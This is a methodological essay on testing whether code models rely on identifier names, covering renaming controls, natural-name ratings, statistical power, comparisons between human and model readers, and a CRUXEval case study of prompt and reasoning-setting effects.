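| Keyword arguments, which label the inputs in a call | `count_above(values=prices, limit=5)` fails if only the definition changes `limit` to `floor` | Find every call and change its labels too |
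| Reflection, in which a program looks up its own parts by name | `getattr(order, "limit")` looks for a part of `order` called `limit` | Search for `getattr`, `globals`, `eval` and similar functions |
| Serialisation, in which a program saves its data as text | A field called `price` may become the label "price" in a saved file | Compare the saved files, and load an old file with the new program |
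| Inheritance, in which one class replaces a method of another | The replacement stops working if only one of the two methods gets a new name | Rename all the related methods or none |
| External libraries and frameworks | Many test runners run only functions whose names start with `test_` | Leave names that outside code defines or expects |

Shen and colleagues hid external names without breaking the program. They added a line that gives the external function a local name, as in `size = len`, and used the local name from then on. The original name still appears once, and the program is longer. To measure the effect of the extra code, they added a similar but useless block to programs that kept their original names.

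That control was essential because the useless block alone lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo (January 2024) from 78% to 64% when it judged whether a description matched a function. With neutral names and the useless block, it scored 56.2%, and also hiding the external names lowered this only to 53.7%. GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) lost less than one percentage point from the useless block and almost four from hiding the external names.

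### Old cues and impossible new names

The old names can also remain in the text around the code. If `sum_below` keeps the comment "count the values above the limit", the comment reveals what the function does. An error message, the name of a test or file, or an example in the prompt might do the same. The tester should search everything the model receives for the old names and for the words in them.

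Replacing every match automatically can damage a task's written description, because many identifiers are also ordinary words. In *ALIAS*, it would have damaged 45 descriptions, so the researchers left most lowercase words alone. The descriptions therefore kept 91% of the subject words they shared with the original identifiers. For example, one renamed task still asked for a "barrier synchronization protocol". Leaving these words in kept the tasks clear, but it meant the experiment tested the loss of identifiers, not of all clues to the subject.

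The opposite mistake is to require a name that the model cannot know. The usual grading in *ALIAS* identified properties by name, but in 78 of the 111 tasks the description left out at least one required name. A model could sometimes guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`, but not the random string `Octvcq` that replaced it. On these 78 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) fell from 11.3% to zero after the renaming.

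The researchers then graded the same answers by behaviour, ignoring names, on the 90 tasks where they could use both methods. The drop after renaming shrank from 10.4 percentage points to 3.1 for Opus 4.8, and from 2.4 to zero for GPT-5 (August 2025). Most of the apparent drop had come from the grading. Ordinary unit tests can cause the same problem because they call functions by name. The tester should rename the functions in the tests and tell the model every name the tests use.

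It also helps to measure what the renaming removed. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), the researchers meant to break the links between where a program sets a variable and where it uses it. They instead renamed the variables consistently, which preserved every link, and they wrote a full draft about the supposed effect before a check revealed the error. A renaming study needs to preserve those links, so it should report that they all survived, along with the share of identifiers it changed and the share of the original words still visible.

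### Side effects of the new names

Even a consistent renaming can make code harder to process for reasons other than meaning. For example, longer names use up more of a token limit. Wen and colleagues cut off inputs after 2,000 tokens, so a program with long names could lose its last lines. In *ALIAS*, the small models that the researchers trained could write only 1,024 tokens, and answers in the renamed version hit this limit more often. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the 43 tasks with no unfinished answers. In this subset, renaming lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (2024) on unseen tasks by 9.8 points, compared with 4.9 points overall, so unfinished answers don't explain the drop. Researchers can check for this problem in any study by counting tokens and unfinished answers in each version.

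A name's length can even affect whether a program is valid. The TLA+ parser uses how formulas line up on the page, so *ALIAS* gave each random name the same number of characters as the original.

Rare strings are another possible cause, since a model has seldom or never seen them in training, so Spiess and colleagues used common names from real projects. One way to check is to compare random strings with meaningful new names. When *ALIAS* compared them for Opus 4.8 and graded by name, the scores were equivalent within a margin of five points. This suggests that rarity mattered little there, but the grading problem kept both scores low and could have hidden a difference.

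Even ordinary placeholders risk looking alike, because a long function may contain both `var11` and `var12`. The tester can count how many characters differ between the two most similar names in each renamed program, and compare that with the count for the original. Repeating the test with placeholders that are easier to tell apart would show whether the similarity affects the results.

Finally, names can be odd in combination. In one Java function that multiplied `val1` by `val2`, an automatic renaming changed `val1` to `b5saeqw1` and left `val2` alone. The function behaved the same, but no programmer would name a pair of numbers that way. The simplest check is to show programmers both versions and ask whether the new one looks like code someone would write.

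### What programmers consider natural

Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) made this check on a large scale in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*. They first interviewed four senior developers, then decided to count a change as unnatural if it makes code less readable or breaks its conventions. Ten other developers then judged 1,098 changes to 220 buggy Java programs, with five developers assigned to each change. This took about 60 hours and cost around $800.

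At least four of the five judges considered 58.8% of the changes natural and 19.3% unnatural (58.4% and 19.5% in the study's detailed counts). They were more divided on the rest. For changes of variable names, the figures were 61% and 16%. Agreement between the judges was only fair, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so these percentages are rough.

The name changes in this study were also fairly mild. One method shortened a name to its first letter, and the other used a small language model to suggest a substitute, such as `arr` for `list`. Neutral placeholders and misleading names would probably seem much less natural, since they are meant to make code less readable. It therefore makes sense to require naturalness of versions meant as natural alternatives, but not of every version in a renaming test. Whether unnatural code is a fair test of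 reasoning is a separate dispute.

Le-Cong and colleagues then measured how the changes affected seven automatic repair tools, all from 2023 or earlier. The table shows the percentage drop in each tool's number of correct repairs.

| Repair tool | All changes | Natural changes only |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaRepair | −17.9% | −11.8% |
| Recoder | −14.0% | −6.5% |
| SequenceR | −31.4% | −29.7% |
| SelfAPR | −25.5% | −22.5% |
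| RewardRepair | −35.6% | −28.6% |
| InCoder | −9.0% | −1.5% |
| RepairLLaMA | −23.2% | −23.1% |

Leaving out unnatural and disputed changes made every drop smaller. InCoder's nearly disappeared, while RepairLLaMA's hardly changed. Most of the drop remained for five of the seven tools, so unnatural code exaggerated a real weakness. The two columns cover slightly different sets of bugs because some bugs had no natural version.

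Le-Cong and colleagues describe the effects of unnatural changes as false alarms. Unnatural changes accounted for 24.6% of the cases in which a repair got better or worse, but they also made up about 19.5% of all changes. An unnatural change was therefore about 1.35 times as likely as a natural one to affect the quality of a repair. These figures include rewritten expressions and statements as well as renaming, so they don't isolate the effect of unnatural names. Natural renaming also affected the quality of repairs, for 7% to 22% of the bugs depending on the tool.

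Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers tried to automate them. Their measure is the change in cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, relative to the original code. Given one natural and one unnatural change, it would rank them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to flag suspicious programs for a person to check, but not to replace human judgement.

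### A checklist for published studies

| Question for a reviewer | What a convincing study provides |
|---|---|
| Can readers see what changed? | The original and renamed programs, and the code that renamed them |
| Which names did the researchers change? | Rules for which names could change, and the number changed in each program |
| Did the tool understand scope? | Renaming based on a syntax tree and bindings, not a text search |
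| Did every reference keep its binding? | An alpha-equivalence check, which the researchers tried out on deliberate capture bugs |
| Does the program behave as before? | Matching results on every input in the test and on additional inputs |
| What happened to programs that failed the checks? | The number that failed, and the same set of programs in every version |
| Could the old names still help? | A search of comments, strings, tests and prompts for the old names and their words |
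| Could a correct answer fail because of a name? | Grading by behaviour, or a prompt that states every required name |
| Did the researchers add any code? | A control with similar extra code and the original names |
| Could length explain the result? | Token counts, and the number of inputs cut short and answers left unfinished |
| Could rare or similar names explain it? | A comparison with common, easily distinguished names that have no relevant meaning |
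| Are the "natural" names natural? | Ratings from programmers, with a measure of how well they agreed |

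## Comparing people and models on the same programs

Once the renamed programs pass these checks, the tester can give them to both people and models. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (June 2026), Le and colleagues asked seven language models to predict the outputs of the 20 functions from the student experiment, in the same five versions. Because the programs and inputs match, a difference in scores should come from differences between the people and the models or from how each group took the test.

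### Seven small models and fifty students

All seven models were small and open, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). All are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Four were reasoning models, Llama 3.1 8B was trained to follow instructions, and CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder were specialised for code.

Le and colleagues used 21 prompts. In some, they asked the model for a quick answer, and in others they told it to run the code line by line or check its work. Some prompts included hints or a worked example. In one, they gave the model an unrelated key to remember, in another they put irrelevant code first, and in a third they cut the answer off after 50 tokens. They ran one prompt five times and the rest once, so each model answered every question 25 times, giving 500 answers per model for each version of the 20 functions.

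| Reader | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names | Altered control flow | Altered flow and neutral names | Correlation with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.2% | 31.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B (2025, reasoning) | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| SmolLM3 3B (2025, reasoning) | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 33.0% | 0.36 |
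| Phi-4-mini (2025, reasoning) | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (2025, reasoning) | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% | 16.8% | 19.8% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (2023) | 9.4% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 12.4% | 12.2% | 0.10 |
| CodeLlama 7B (2023) | 12.4% | 13.2% | 9.6% | 10.8% | 11.4% | 0.02 |

Neutral names made almost no difference to the two best models' scores, but misleading names lowered them by 12 and 11 percentage points. The students' scores fell by about 2 points with either. The student figures are too imprecise to show that misleading names harm models more than they harm people.

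The last column shows how closely the questions that were hard for each model match those that were hard for the students. It gives the correlation between their accuracy rankings of the 100 questions (20 functions in five versions), which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the reasoning models and close to zero for the rest. Le and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have difficulty for the same reasons as the students, whereas the other models fail for different reasons.

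### Reading the correlations

Phi-4-mini has the highest correlation and the lowest overall accuracy. It gave about 106 correct answers out of 2,500, or roughly one per question. A model that nearly always fails will tend to succeed on questions that are easy to guess, such as those where a function returns true or false. Students may guess on these questions too, so the correlation could partly reflect how easy each answer is to guess. A tester could check this by leaving out the true-or-false questions.

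The near-zero scores also reflect the prompts as much as the models. Phi-4-mini got none of the 20 original functions right when prompted only for the output, but got 13 right when instructed to work line by line and given a worked example. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reviews similar cases, in which the incidental demands of a task hid what a model could do. The students all had the same instructions, so nothing they did corresponds to an average over 21 prompts.

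Some prompts also stopped the reasoning models before they had finished. On a larger set of programs in the same study, a correct answer took more than 900 tokens of reasoning on average, so a model limited to 50 can do little more than guess. SmolLM3 was right 49.6% of the time when it reached a final answer but about 39% of the time overall, so about a fifth of its attempts must have ended without an answer.

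The programming language may explain some of the correlations. Students answered 46% of the Python questions correctly and 27% of the JavaScript ones. All four reasoning models also did better in Python, while the two code models did slightly better in JavaScript. These language differences alone would raise the correlations for the reasoning models and lower those for the code models, even if students and models got different questions wrong within each language. Calculating the correlations separately for Python and JavaScript would remove this effect.

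The contrast between the two groups of models is also less sharp than it looks. With 100 questions, the 95% interval is about 0.11 to 0.47 for Qwen3's correlation of 0.30, and about −0.10 to 0.29 for DeepSeek-Coder's 0.10. Of these two correlations, only Qwen3's is statistically significant, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The difference between Phi-4-mini and CodeLlama is much harder to attribute to chance. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 100 questions come from only 20 functions.

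Another limitation has the opposite effect and may make the figures understate how much the reasoning models agree with people. Each question had only about six student answers, so the students' ranking is very noisy, and noise tends to pull correlations toward zero.

Le and colleagues also compared the models with students at three levels of experience. The reasoning models' average correlations were between 0.24 and 0.30 at every level, with no reliable difference between levels. The "experts" did better with misleading names (55.6%) than with the original names (40.5%), a larger gain than any model showed. But these experts were undergraduates with more than a year's experience of the language. Feitelson recommends counting people as professionals only if they have at least five years of paid programming experience, and excluding anyone between novice and professional from the comparison.

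The experts' gain is also based on very few answers. They got 17 out of 42 right with the original names and 15 out of 27 with misleading ones, a gain of 15 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 24 points either way. This doesn't establish that experienced programmers read code better when its names are misleading, so a model that doesn't show the same pattern may still resemble them.

Even a perfect correlation would be little evidence about the effect of names, because some functions are harder than others whatever their names. To find out whether names affect people and models alike, a tester should calculate how much misleading names change the accuracy on each function, then correlate the changes for people with those for models. The student data are too sparse for this, because with about six answers per version, the estimated change for a single function has a standard error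 of about 28 percentage points.

### Shared difficulty and shared method

Researchers can also compare people and models by what surprises them. In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) used Annabelle Bergum and colleagues' recordings of brain activity and eye movements. In that experiment, 24 programmers each worked out the results of 72 short Java snippets. Some snippets contained an "atom of confusion", a small, legal construct that programmers often misread. For example, in `int R = 3 + V1++;`, the `++` adds 1 to `V1` only after the old value has gone into the sum. The clean version does the addition first and then increases `V1` in a separate statement.

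Electrodes over the front of a programmer's head pick up a stronger positive signal about 400 to 800 milliseconds after the programmer looks at a confusing construct. The same signal appears when people read a sentence with a plausible but unexpected ending. To compare a model with the programmers, Abdelsalam and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each token (1 divided by its probability) for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from 2024, and took the highest value within each construct.

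Perplexity was higher for the confusing constructs than for their clean counterparts. Among the confusing constructs, higher perplexity went with stronger brain responses, with a correlation of 0.47, compared with only 0.05 among the clean ones. Abdelsalam and colleagues then searched the code for peaks in perplexity, without using the known locations of the confusing constructs, and found 64% of them. Several smaller models gave similar results.

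The study is good evidence that people and models react to some of the same unusual constructs, but it provides little evidence about names. The snippets used neutral names such as `V1` and `R`, and the automatic search discarded perplexity peaks at identifiers because a name is hard to predict when it first appears. The model also never had to work out a snippet's output. Its perplexity measures how poorly it predicted the text, which doesn't show how it would have solved the problem.

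The same code can be hard for people and models even if they process it differently, so shared difficulty doesn't show that they use the same method. Odd constructs are rare both in the code programmers read and in models' training data, so they will be unexpected for both. Longer programs give both more chances to make mistakes. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026) links models' errors in output prediction to structural complexity, and the students' accuracy also generally fell as functions got longer.

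Vision researchers have met the same problem, because a system that matches human performance may do so by a different mechanism. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) distinguish mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary. Others had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks required feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, but Funke and colleagues found that feedback might not be necessary.

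Giving the same wrong answers is better evidence that people and models use the same method than finding the same programs difficult. If `sum_below` receives the list [3, 8, 4, 9, 7] and the limit 5, the correct answer is 3 and the name-implied answer is 7. A reader who loses count will probably say 2 or 4. If both people and models say 7 much more often with misleading names than with neutral ones, the names are causing both to make the same mistake. Answers marked wrong can also have different causes. When the correct answer was 927, most students who got it wrong gave a far smaller number, whereas a model that made an arithmetic slip would more likely give a number in the hundreds.

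Agreement scores can also be misleading. In *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) gave nine models multiple-choice questions that 63 people had answered about Java programs in an earlier study. They counted a program as understood if the reader got at least half the questions right. They calculated F1, a score out of 100 that combines two shares: the share of programs understood by the model that people also understood, and the share of programs understood by people that the model also understood. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 72.2.

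People had understood the program in 57% of the cases, so a rule that labels every program "understood" would get an F1 score of 72.6. AUC measures how often a model does better on a program that people understood than on one they didn't, and guessing scores 50. GPT-4o scored 58.6 and GPT-4 scored 46.6. Rong and colleagues call the overall result partial alignment, but these figures give little reason to think that the models and the people understood the same programs. They also report that the models agree most with professional developers. F1 rises automatically for any group that understands more of the programs, so that result should also be compared with the score from labeling every program "understood".

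In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), standard measures of code complexity did little to predict which input-output questions models answered correctly, scoring 0.63 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. These measures don't predict human understanding well either. Simone Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 such measures, and none correlated strongly with how well people understood code. Models and people may therefore still find the same programs hard.

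### How precise the student results are

The students answered 53 of 131 questions correctly with the original names and 41 of 106 with neutral names, a drop of 1.8 percentage points. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of answers, the standard error of the drop is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = √(0.405 × 0.595/131 + 0.387 × 0.613/106) ≈ 0.064

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 12.5 points, in each direction. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 14-point drop to an 11-point rise. The experiment couldn't measure a small effect, so it doesn't show that renaming does people little harm.

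A tester can work out in advance how many answers a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers in each condition should be about

7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*d*²

The table applies this to readers who are right 40.5% of the time with the original names.

| True drop in accuracy | Answers needed in each condition |
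|---|---|
| 2 points | about 9,400 |
| 5 points | about 1,500 |
| 10 points | about 360 |
| 20 points | about 80 |

The student experiment had enough answers to reliably detect only drops of about 18 points or more. Detecting a 2-point drop would take nearly 1,600 students, each answering 12 questions, six in each condition.

The results for each language are larger but no more precise. Neutral names lowered accuracy by 22 points in JavaScript (from 29 of 67 to 10 of 47) and raised it by 15 points in Python (from 24 of 64 to 31 of 59). Each change has an interval of about 17 points either way, so only the JavaScript drop is statistically significant. The two changes differ by 37 points, with an interval of about 24 points either way, so on this calculation chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

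But the calculation wrongly treats every answer as independent. Each student answered several questions, and several students answered each question. If renaming makes one function much harder, six wrong answers about that function are weaker evidence about renaming in general than six wrong answers about six functions. When *m* answers in a group have a correlation of *r*, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If there were six answers per function in each condition and a correlation of 0.2 remained between them in the comparison, the variance would double and every interval would become about 1.4 times as wide. The interval for the overall drop would grow from 12.5 to nearly 18 points either way, and the JavaScript drop would no longer be significant.

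### Comparing changes from different starting points

DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B started at 64% correct and the students at 40%, so the same change in percentage points may not mean the same thing for both. For example, a reader who is right 5% of the time can't lose 12 points. Statisticians usually compare such changes in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. A fall of 0.5 in log-odds lowers a reader's accuracy from 50% to 38%, from 95% to 92%, or from 5% to 3%.

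In this comparison, an interaction would mean that misleading names affect models and people differently. Whether there seems to be one can depend on the scale. *Non-significant p-values?* shows how equal effects in log-odds turn into unequal effects in percentages. According to *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, which deals with why repeated statements seem truer, changing the scale can also make some interactions disappear. The tester should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

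With misleading names, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B fell from 63.8% to 51.8%, with 500 answers in each condition:

ln(0.518/0.482) − ln(0.638/0.362) = 0.07 − 0.57 ≈ −0.49

The students went from 53 correct and 78 wrong to 46 correct and 75 wrong:

ln(46/75) − ln(53/78) = −0.49 − (−0.39) = −0.10

The model's log-odds fell by 0.39 more than the students' did. To find the standard error of each change, the tester adds up 1 divided by each of the four counts of correct and wrong answers, then takes the square root. This gives 0.13 for the model and 0.26 for the students. The standard error of the gap is √(0.13² + 0.26²), or about 0.29, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.2 to 1.0. Because this interval includes both zero and large differences, the results show neither that misleading names hurt the model more than the students nor that the effects are equal.

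The model's standard error is probably too small as well, because its 500 answers are 25 attempts at the same 20 functions. The comparison also shares the student experiment's problem that function names were placeholders in every version except the misleading one.

In JavaScript, misleading names lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.8 for both the model and the students. The whole difference in how the names affected them comes from Python, where the model's accuracy fell from 70% to 65% while the students' rose from 38% to 50%. There is too little data to settle what happened in either language, but the results don't support a general claim that models are more easily misled than people.

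### Designing a fair comparison

To detect a true gap of 0.39 reliably, an experiment would need a little over four times as many answers from both people and the model, or about 540 from people and 2,100 from the model for each kind of name. About 90 people could provide the human answers if each answered six questions with original names and six with misleading ones. A real study should recruit more, because answers about the same function or from the same person are not independent.

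People and models should work on the same programs, with the same inputs and the same replacement names. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends matching trials like this and using people who haven't seen the task before. No person should see two versions of one function, since they might remember the answer. The tester can prepare several booklets, so that a function has its original names in one and misleading names in another. Each booklet should contain the same number of functions of each kind. The functions should appear in random order, because people get better with practice and then get tired.

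A model can answer every version of a function, as long as each one starts a new conversation. The tester can then compare the model's accuracy on two versions of the same function, which removes most of the noise that comes from some functions being harder than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out how to plan a paired comparison of this kind between two models, and the same approach works for two versions of a program. If the model answers each version *K* times, the number of functions needed is about

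7.85 × (*ω*² + 2*σ*²/*K*)/*d*²

Here *ω*² is the variance across functions in the true effect of renaming on accuracy, and *σ*² is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. Suppose *ω* is 20 percentage points, *σ*² is 0.12 and the tester wants to detect an average drop of 5 points. With one answer per version, the test needs about 880 functions. Ten answers per version reduce this to about 200, but further answers cannot reduce it below about 126. Adding functions therefore usually helps more than adding answers. Under the same assumptions, 20 functions with 25 answers each, as Le and colleagues used, could reliably detect only drops of about 14 points or more.

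A person who has seen a function called `smoothArea` that computes a number sequence may distrust the names in every later question, but a model given each question in a new conversation doesn't have the earlier ones in its context. One remedy is to analyse only the first misleading function each person sees. Another is to run the model again with the questions in one long conversation, in the order a person saw them, and check whether the effect of misleading names shrinks for both the person and the model.

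The questions should be neither too easy nor too hard for either group. *Robustness of statistical methods*, a 2019 simulation study, found that when most scores sit near the top or bottom of a scale, measured differences shrink toward zero and their intervals get narrower. Equivalence tests then tend to indicate that the two groups are equivalent. Phi-4-mini's scores of 6% and 4% are therefore not evidence that it is unaffected by misleading names. The tester should choose the questions using answers from people and models outside the main comparison, because some questions will fall in the middle range by luck during selection.

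It is difficult to find questions that suit both people and current models. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, got 99% of one set of short Python programs right with their original names, while the students got about 40% right on the set they were given. Questions hard enough for a strong model may be impossible for an undergraduate with six minutes for each. Testing experienced programmers and giving them more time would narrow the gap. The tester can also include questions of widely varying difficulty and base the main comparison on those that neither group finds trivial or hopeless.

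People and models should get the same instructions, including any worked example and any warning that names may be misleading. Neither should be able to run the code. People should first pass a short test of the programming language, so that unfamiliar syntax doesn't lower their scores, as it may have for some of the students. The same marking rules should apply to both groups. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed the students' near misses by hand, but Le and colleagues required an exact match from the models, so a model could lose a mark for a formatting slip that might be excused in a student's answer.

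Studies should report time limits for both people and models. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that work with images and text. Of these, 49 reported a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit. The equivalent for a model is its reasoning budget, which can lower accuracy if it is too small. The simplest policy is to let both groups finish nearly every question and report how often they didn't.

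A mixed-effects logistic regression can then analyse all the answers together. It predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from the kind of reader and the kind of names, and allows for the fact that some readers are better and some functions harder:

log-odds = *a* + *b* × model + *c* × misleading + *d* × model × misleading + reader effect + function effect

"Model" is 1 for a model and 0 for a person, and "misleading" is 1 for misleading names and 0 for the originals. Without the last two terms, the figures for the students and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B give *a* = −0.39, *b* = 0.95, *c* = −0.10 and *d* = −0.39. For the model with misleading names, these add up to 0.07, which corresponds to its accuracy of 52%. The reader-by-naming interaction, *d*, is the value of interest because it is the effect of misleading names on the model's log-odds minus their effect on the students'. The function effect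 should have two parts, one for how hard the function is and one for how much misleading names change it. Otherwise the regression treats repeated answers about a few unusual functions as strong evidence about functions in general.

A thousand answers from one model are evidence about that model, just as a thousand answers from one programmer would be evidence about that programmer. A claim about models in general needs several models, preferably from different developers. The regression should also let the effect of misleading names vary across individual programmers and models.

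The tester should also decide beforehand how small a gap counts as no meaningful difference. If the limit is 0.3 in log-odds, the tester can conclude that people and models are similarly affected only if the whole interval for *d* lies between −0.3 and 0.3. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B and the students, the interval runs from about −1.0 to 0.2, so the experiment doesn't show whether they are affected similarly or differently.

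## Finding out why a score fell

Even a well-designed comparison can show only that misleading names lower a model's score more than people's scores, not why. The model may have relied on the false names, matched the code to the original program in its training data, miscopied the new names, or had no room to work out the answer. A tester who wants to attribute the drop to poor reasoning has to rule out the other causes.

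### Six explanations and their controls

| Explanation | What it predicts | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost evidence: the old names held useful information | Neutral and misleading names lower the score about equally | Neutral names, on a task that the code settles and on one that it doesn't |
| Active misdirection: the new names suggest a wrong answer | Name-implied answers become more common, and other errors don't | Neutral names, and irrelevant words of the same length |
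| Disrupted recall: the model had memorised the item | Even good alternative names lower the score, and so do new inputs with the old names | New inputs for the original program, and newly written programs |
| Awkward tokens: the new names are hard to copy or tell apart | Rare or similar strings lower the score, but common words don't | Common, unrelated words with the same number of tokens |
| Too little reasoning: the model has no room to trace the code | The drop is larger for programs with many steps and shrinks as the reasoning budget grows | The same questions at several budgets |
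| Prompt sensitivity: the score depends on the wording of the instructions | A new prompt changes the score when the program stays the same | Several prompts, each with the original and the renamed code |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A model that has to answer immediately can't trace a long program, so it may rely on the names, in which case misleading names will lower its score only at small budgets. The tester has to vary the names and the budget together to detect this.

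Controls can help show whether misleading names caused a wrong answer. The JavaScript function `randomNum(max, min)` multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max` and then adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 5)` returns something between 5 and 15, although the names suggest 5 to 10. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model got the range wrong about 87% of the time. The error rate was 93% when the model saw the function alone, so the surrounding code didn't cause the error. With a comment explaining what each parameter did, the rate was still 73%. It fell to 43% when the prompt asked for bugs, so the model could often read the line correctly when asked to check the code. The most direct control would be to rename the parameters `a` and `b`, which should nearly eliminate the error if the names cause it.

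Misleading words can also change the outputs a model predicts. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 sets of three short Python functions. In each set, the names and comments agreed with the code in one version, another version changed a word, such as "even" to "odd", and the third changed the code instead. The changes didn't alter the number of tokens, which rules out length as a cause. Four open models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, often gave the answer the misleading words implied. But the researchers kept only examples in which the conflict affected at least one of the models, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary code.

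The best way to control for awkward tokens is to choose replacements that take one token each. The unfamiliar operator symbols in Thimmaiah's experiment each took several. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, switched to single-token symbols, and open models still did especially badly with them. Splitting unfamiliar symbols into several tokens therefore can't be the whole problem, though this experiment also used a different task, which was to determine whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke.

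### GPT-5.2 on CRUXEval

The study by Spiess and colleagues shows how easily a tester could blame the wrong cause for a lower score. The researchers started with CRUXEval's short Python functions and changed the names, the code, the inputs and the prompt. The first three rows of the table give results on the benchmark's original inputs. The other four give results on the 684 programs for which the researchers could generate ten new inputs each.

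| Test | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5 Nano (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs | 99.2% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| New names | 75.8% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| Code rewritten in other ways | 76.4% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| Original inputs, original prompt | 99.1% | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| New inputs, original prompt | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Original inputs, changed prompt | 76.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |
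| New inputs, changed prompt | 76.0% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

New inputs, which left every name in place, lowered GPT-5.2's score almost as much as changing the names did, so the first two rows alone don't show that it depends heavily on names. The names in CRUXEval also carry little information, and removing them did little harm to the scores of the models that Lam and colleagues tested.

The most revealing row is the one for the changed prompt, where GPT-5.2 fell from 99.1% to 76.2% on the same programs, with the same names and inputs. Spiess and colleagues had written this prompt to help models predict exceptions, the errors that stop a program. It told the model to analyse the type and value of every variable and to report any exception. One of its two worked examples ended in an exception, although none of the programs in the test raised one.

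New inputs lowered GPT-5.2's score by 19.5 points with the original prompt, but by only 0.2 points with the changed prompt. The model scored 99% only when the names, code, inputs and prompt were all the published ones, and changing any one of them lowered its score to between 76% and 80%. The 99% is therefore the anomaly, and the lower scores are probably closer to what GPT-5.2 could do under these conditions.

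A score in the high seventies is also plausible for a model that answers directly. The older models that Lam and colleagues tested scored between 36% and 71% on the same benchmark when they answered this way.

GPT-5.2's mistakes also clustered in certain programs. It got every input right for 56% of the programs. If a model with 80% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all ten inputs right for only about 10% of programs. This suggests that GPT-5.2 could reliably work out some functions but not others, as we would expect if some take too many steps to work out without writing anything down.

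### The reasoning setting

Spiess and colleagues used each model's default settings, as many developers do, but these gave the models very different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* and its reference page for the model, *GPT-5.2*, both list the default reasoning effort as "none". Models released before GPT-5.1 default to medium effort and don't support "none", according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*. GPT-5 Nano would therefore have reasoned before each answer, while GPT-5.2 would not.

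OpenAI advises developers who use the "none" reasoning setting to encourage the model to think or outline its steps before answering. The CRUXEval prompt instead says "Do NOT output any extra information", and the changed prompt kept that instruction. If GPT-5.2 obeyed, it could not work through the program step by step, either before its answer or in it.

Spiess and colleagues were surprised that the small GPT-5 Nano's score fell less than that of the flagship GPT-5.2. They suggest that Nano may be a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it less sensitive to changes. The difference in reasoning effort is a simpler explanation. Because of that difference, the results for GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro, also a reasoning model, are better evidence about the effect of names than the result for GPT-5.2. Renaming lowered GPT-5 Nano's score by 3.3 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 0.9,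 and only the first drop was statistically significant.

The prompt also affected how often the models identified exceptions. On inputs that made a program fail, GPT-5.2 named the right exception only 15% of the time with the original prompt, which never mentions exceptions. Adding an instruction and an example about exceptions raised its score to 81% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 49% to 98%. A tester who had used only the original prompt might have concluded that these models don't understand errors.

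That instruction may have caused some errors. With the combined prompt, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted exceptions in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. If the rate was similar on the original inputs, such errors would account for only about 4 of the 23 points it lost there.

### Contamination or an unusual baseline

Missing reasoning can explain why GPT-5.2 scored 76%, but not why it scored 99% on the original questions. Contamination is the obvious candidate, because CRUXEval has been public since 2024 and GPT-5.2's training data runs to the end of August 2025. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) also found that small changes to CRUXEval programs lowered scores even when the difficulty barely changed, and interpreted this as a strong sign of memorisation.

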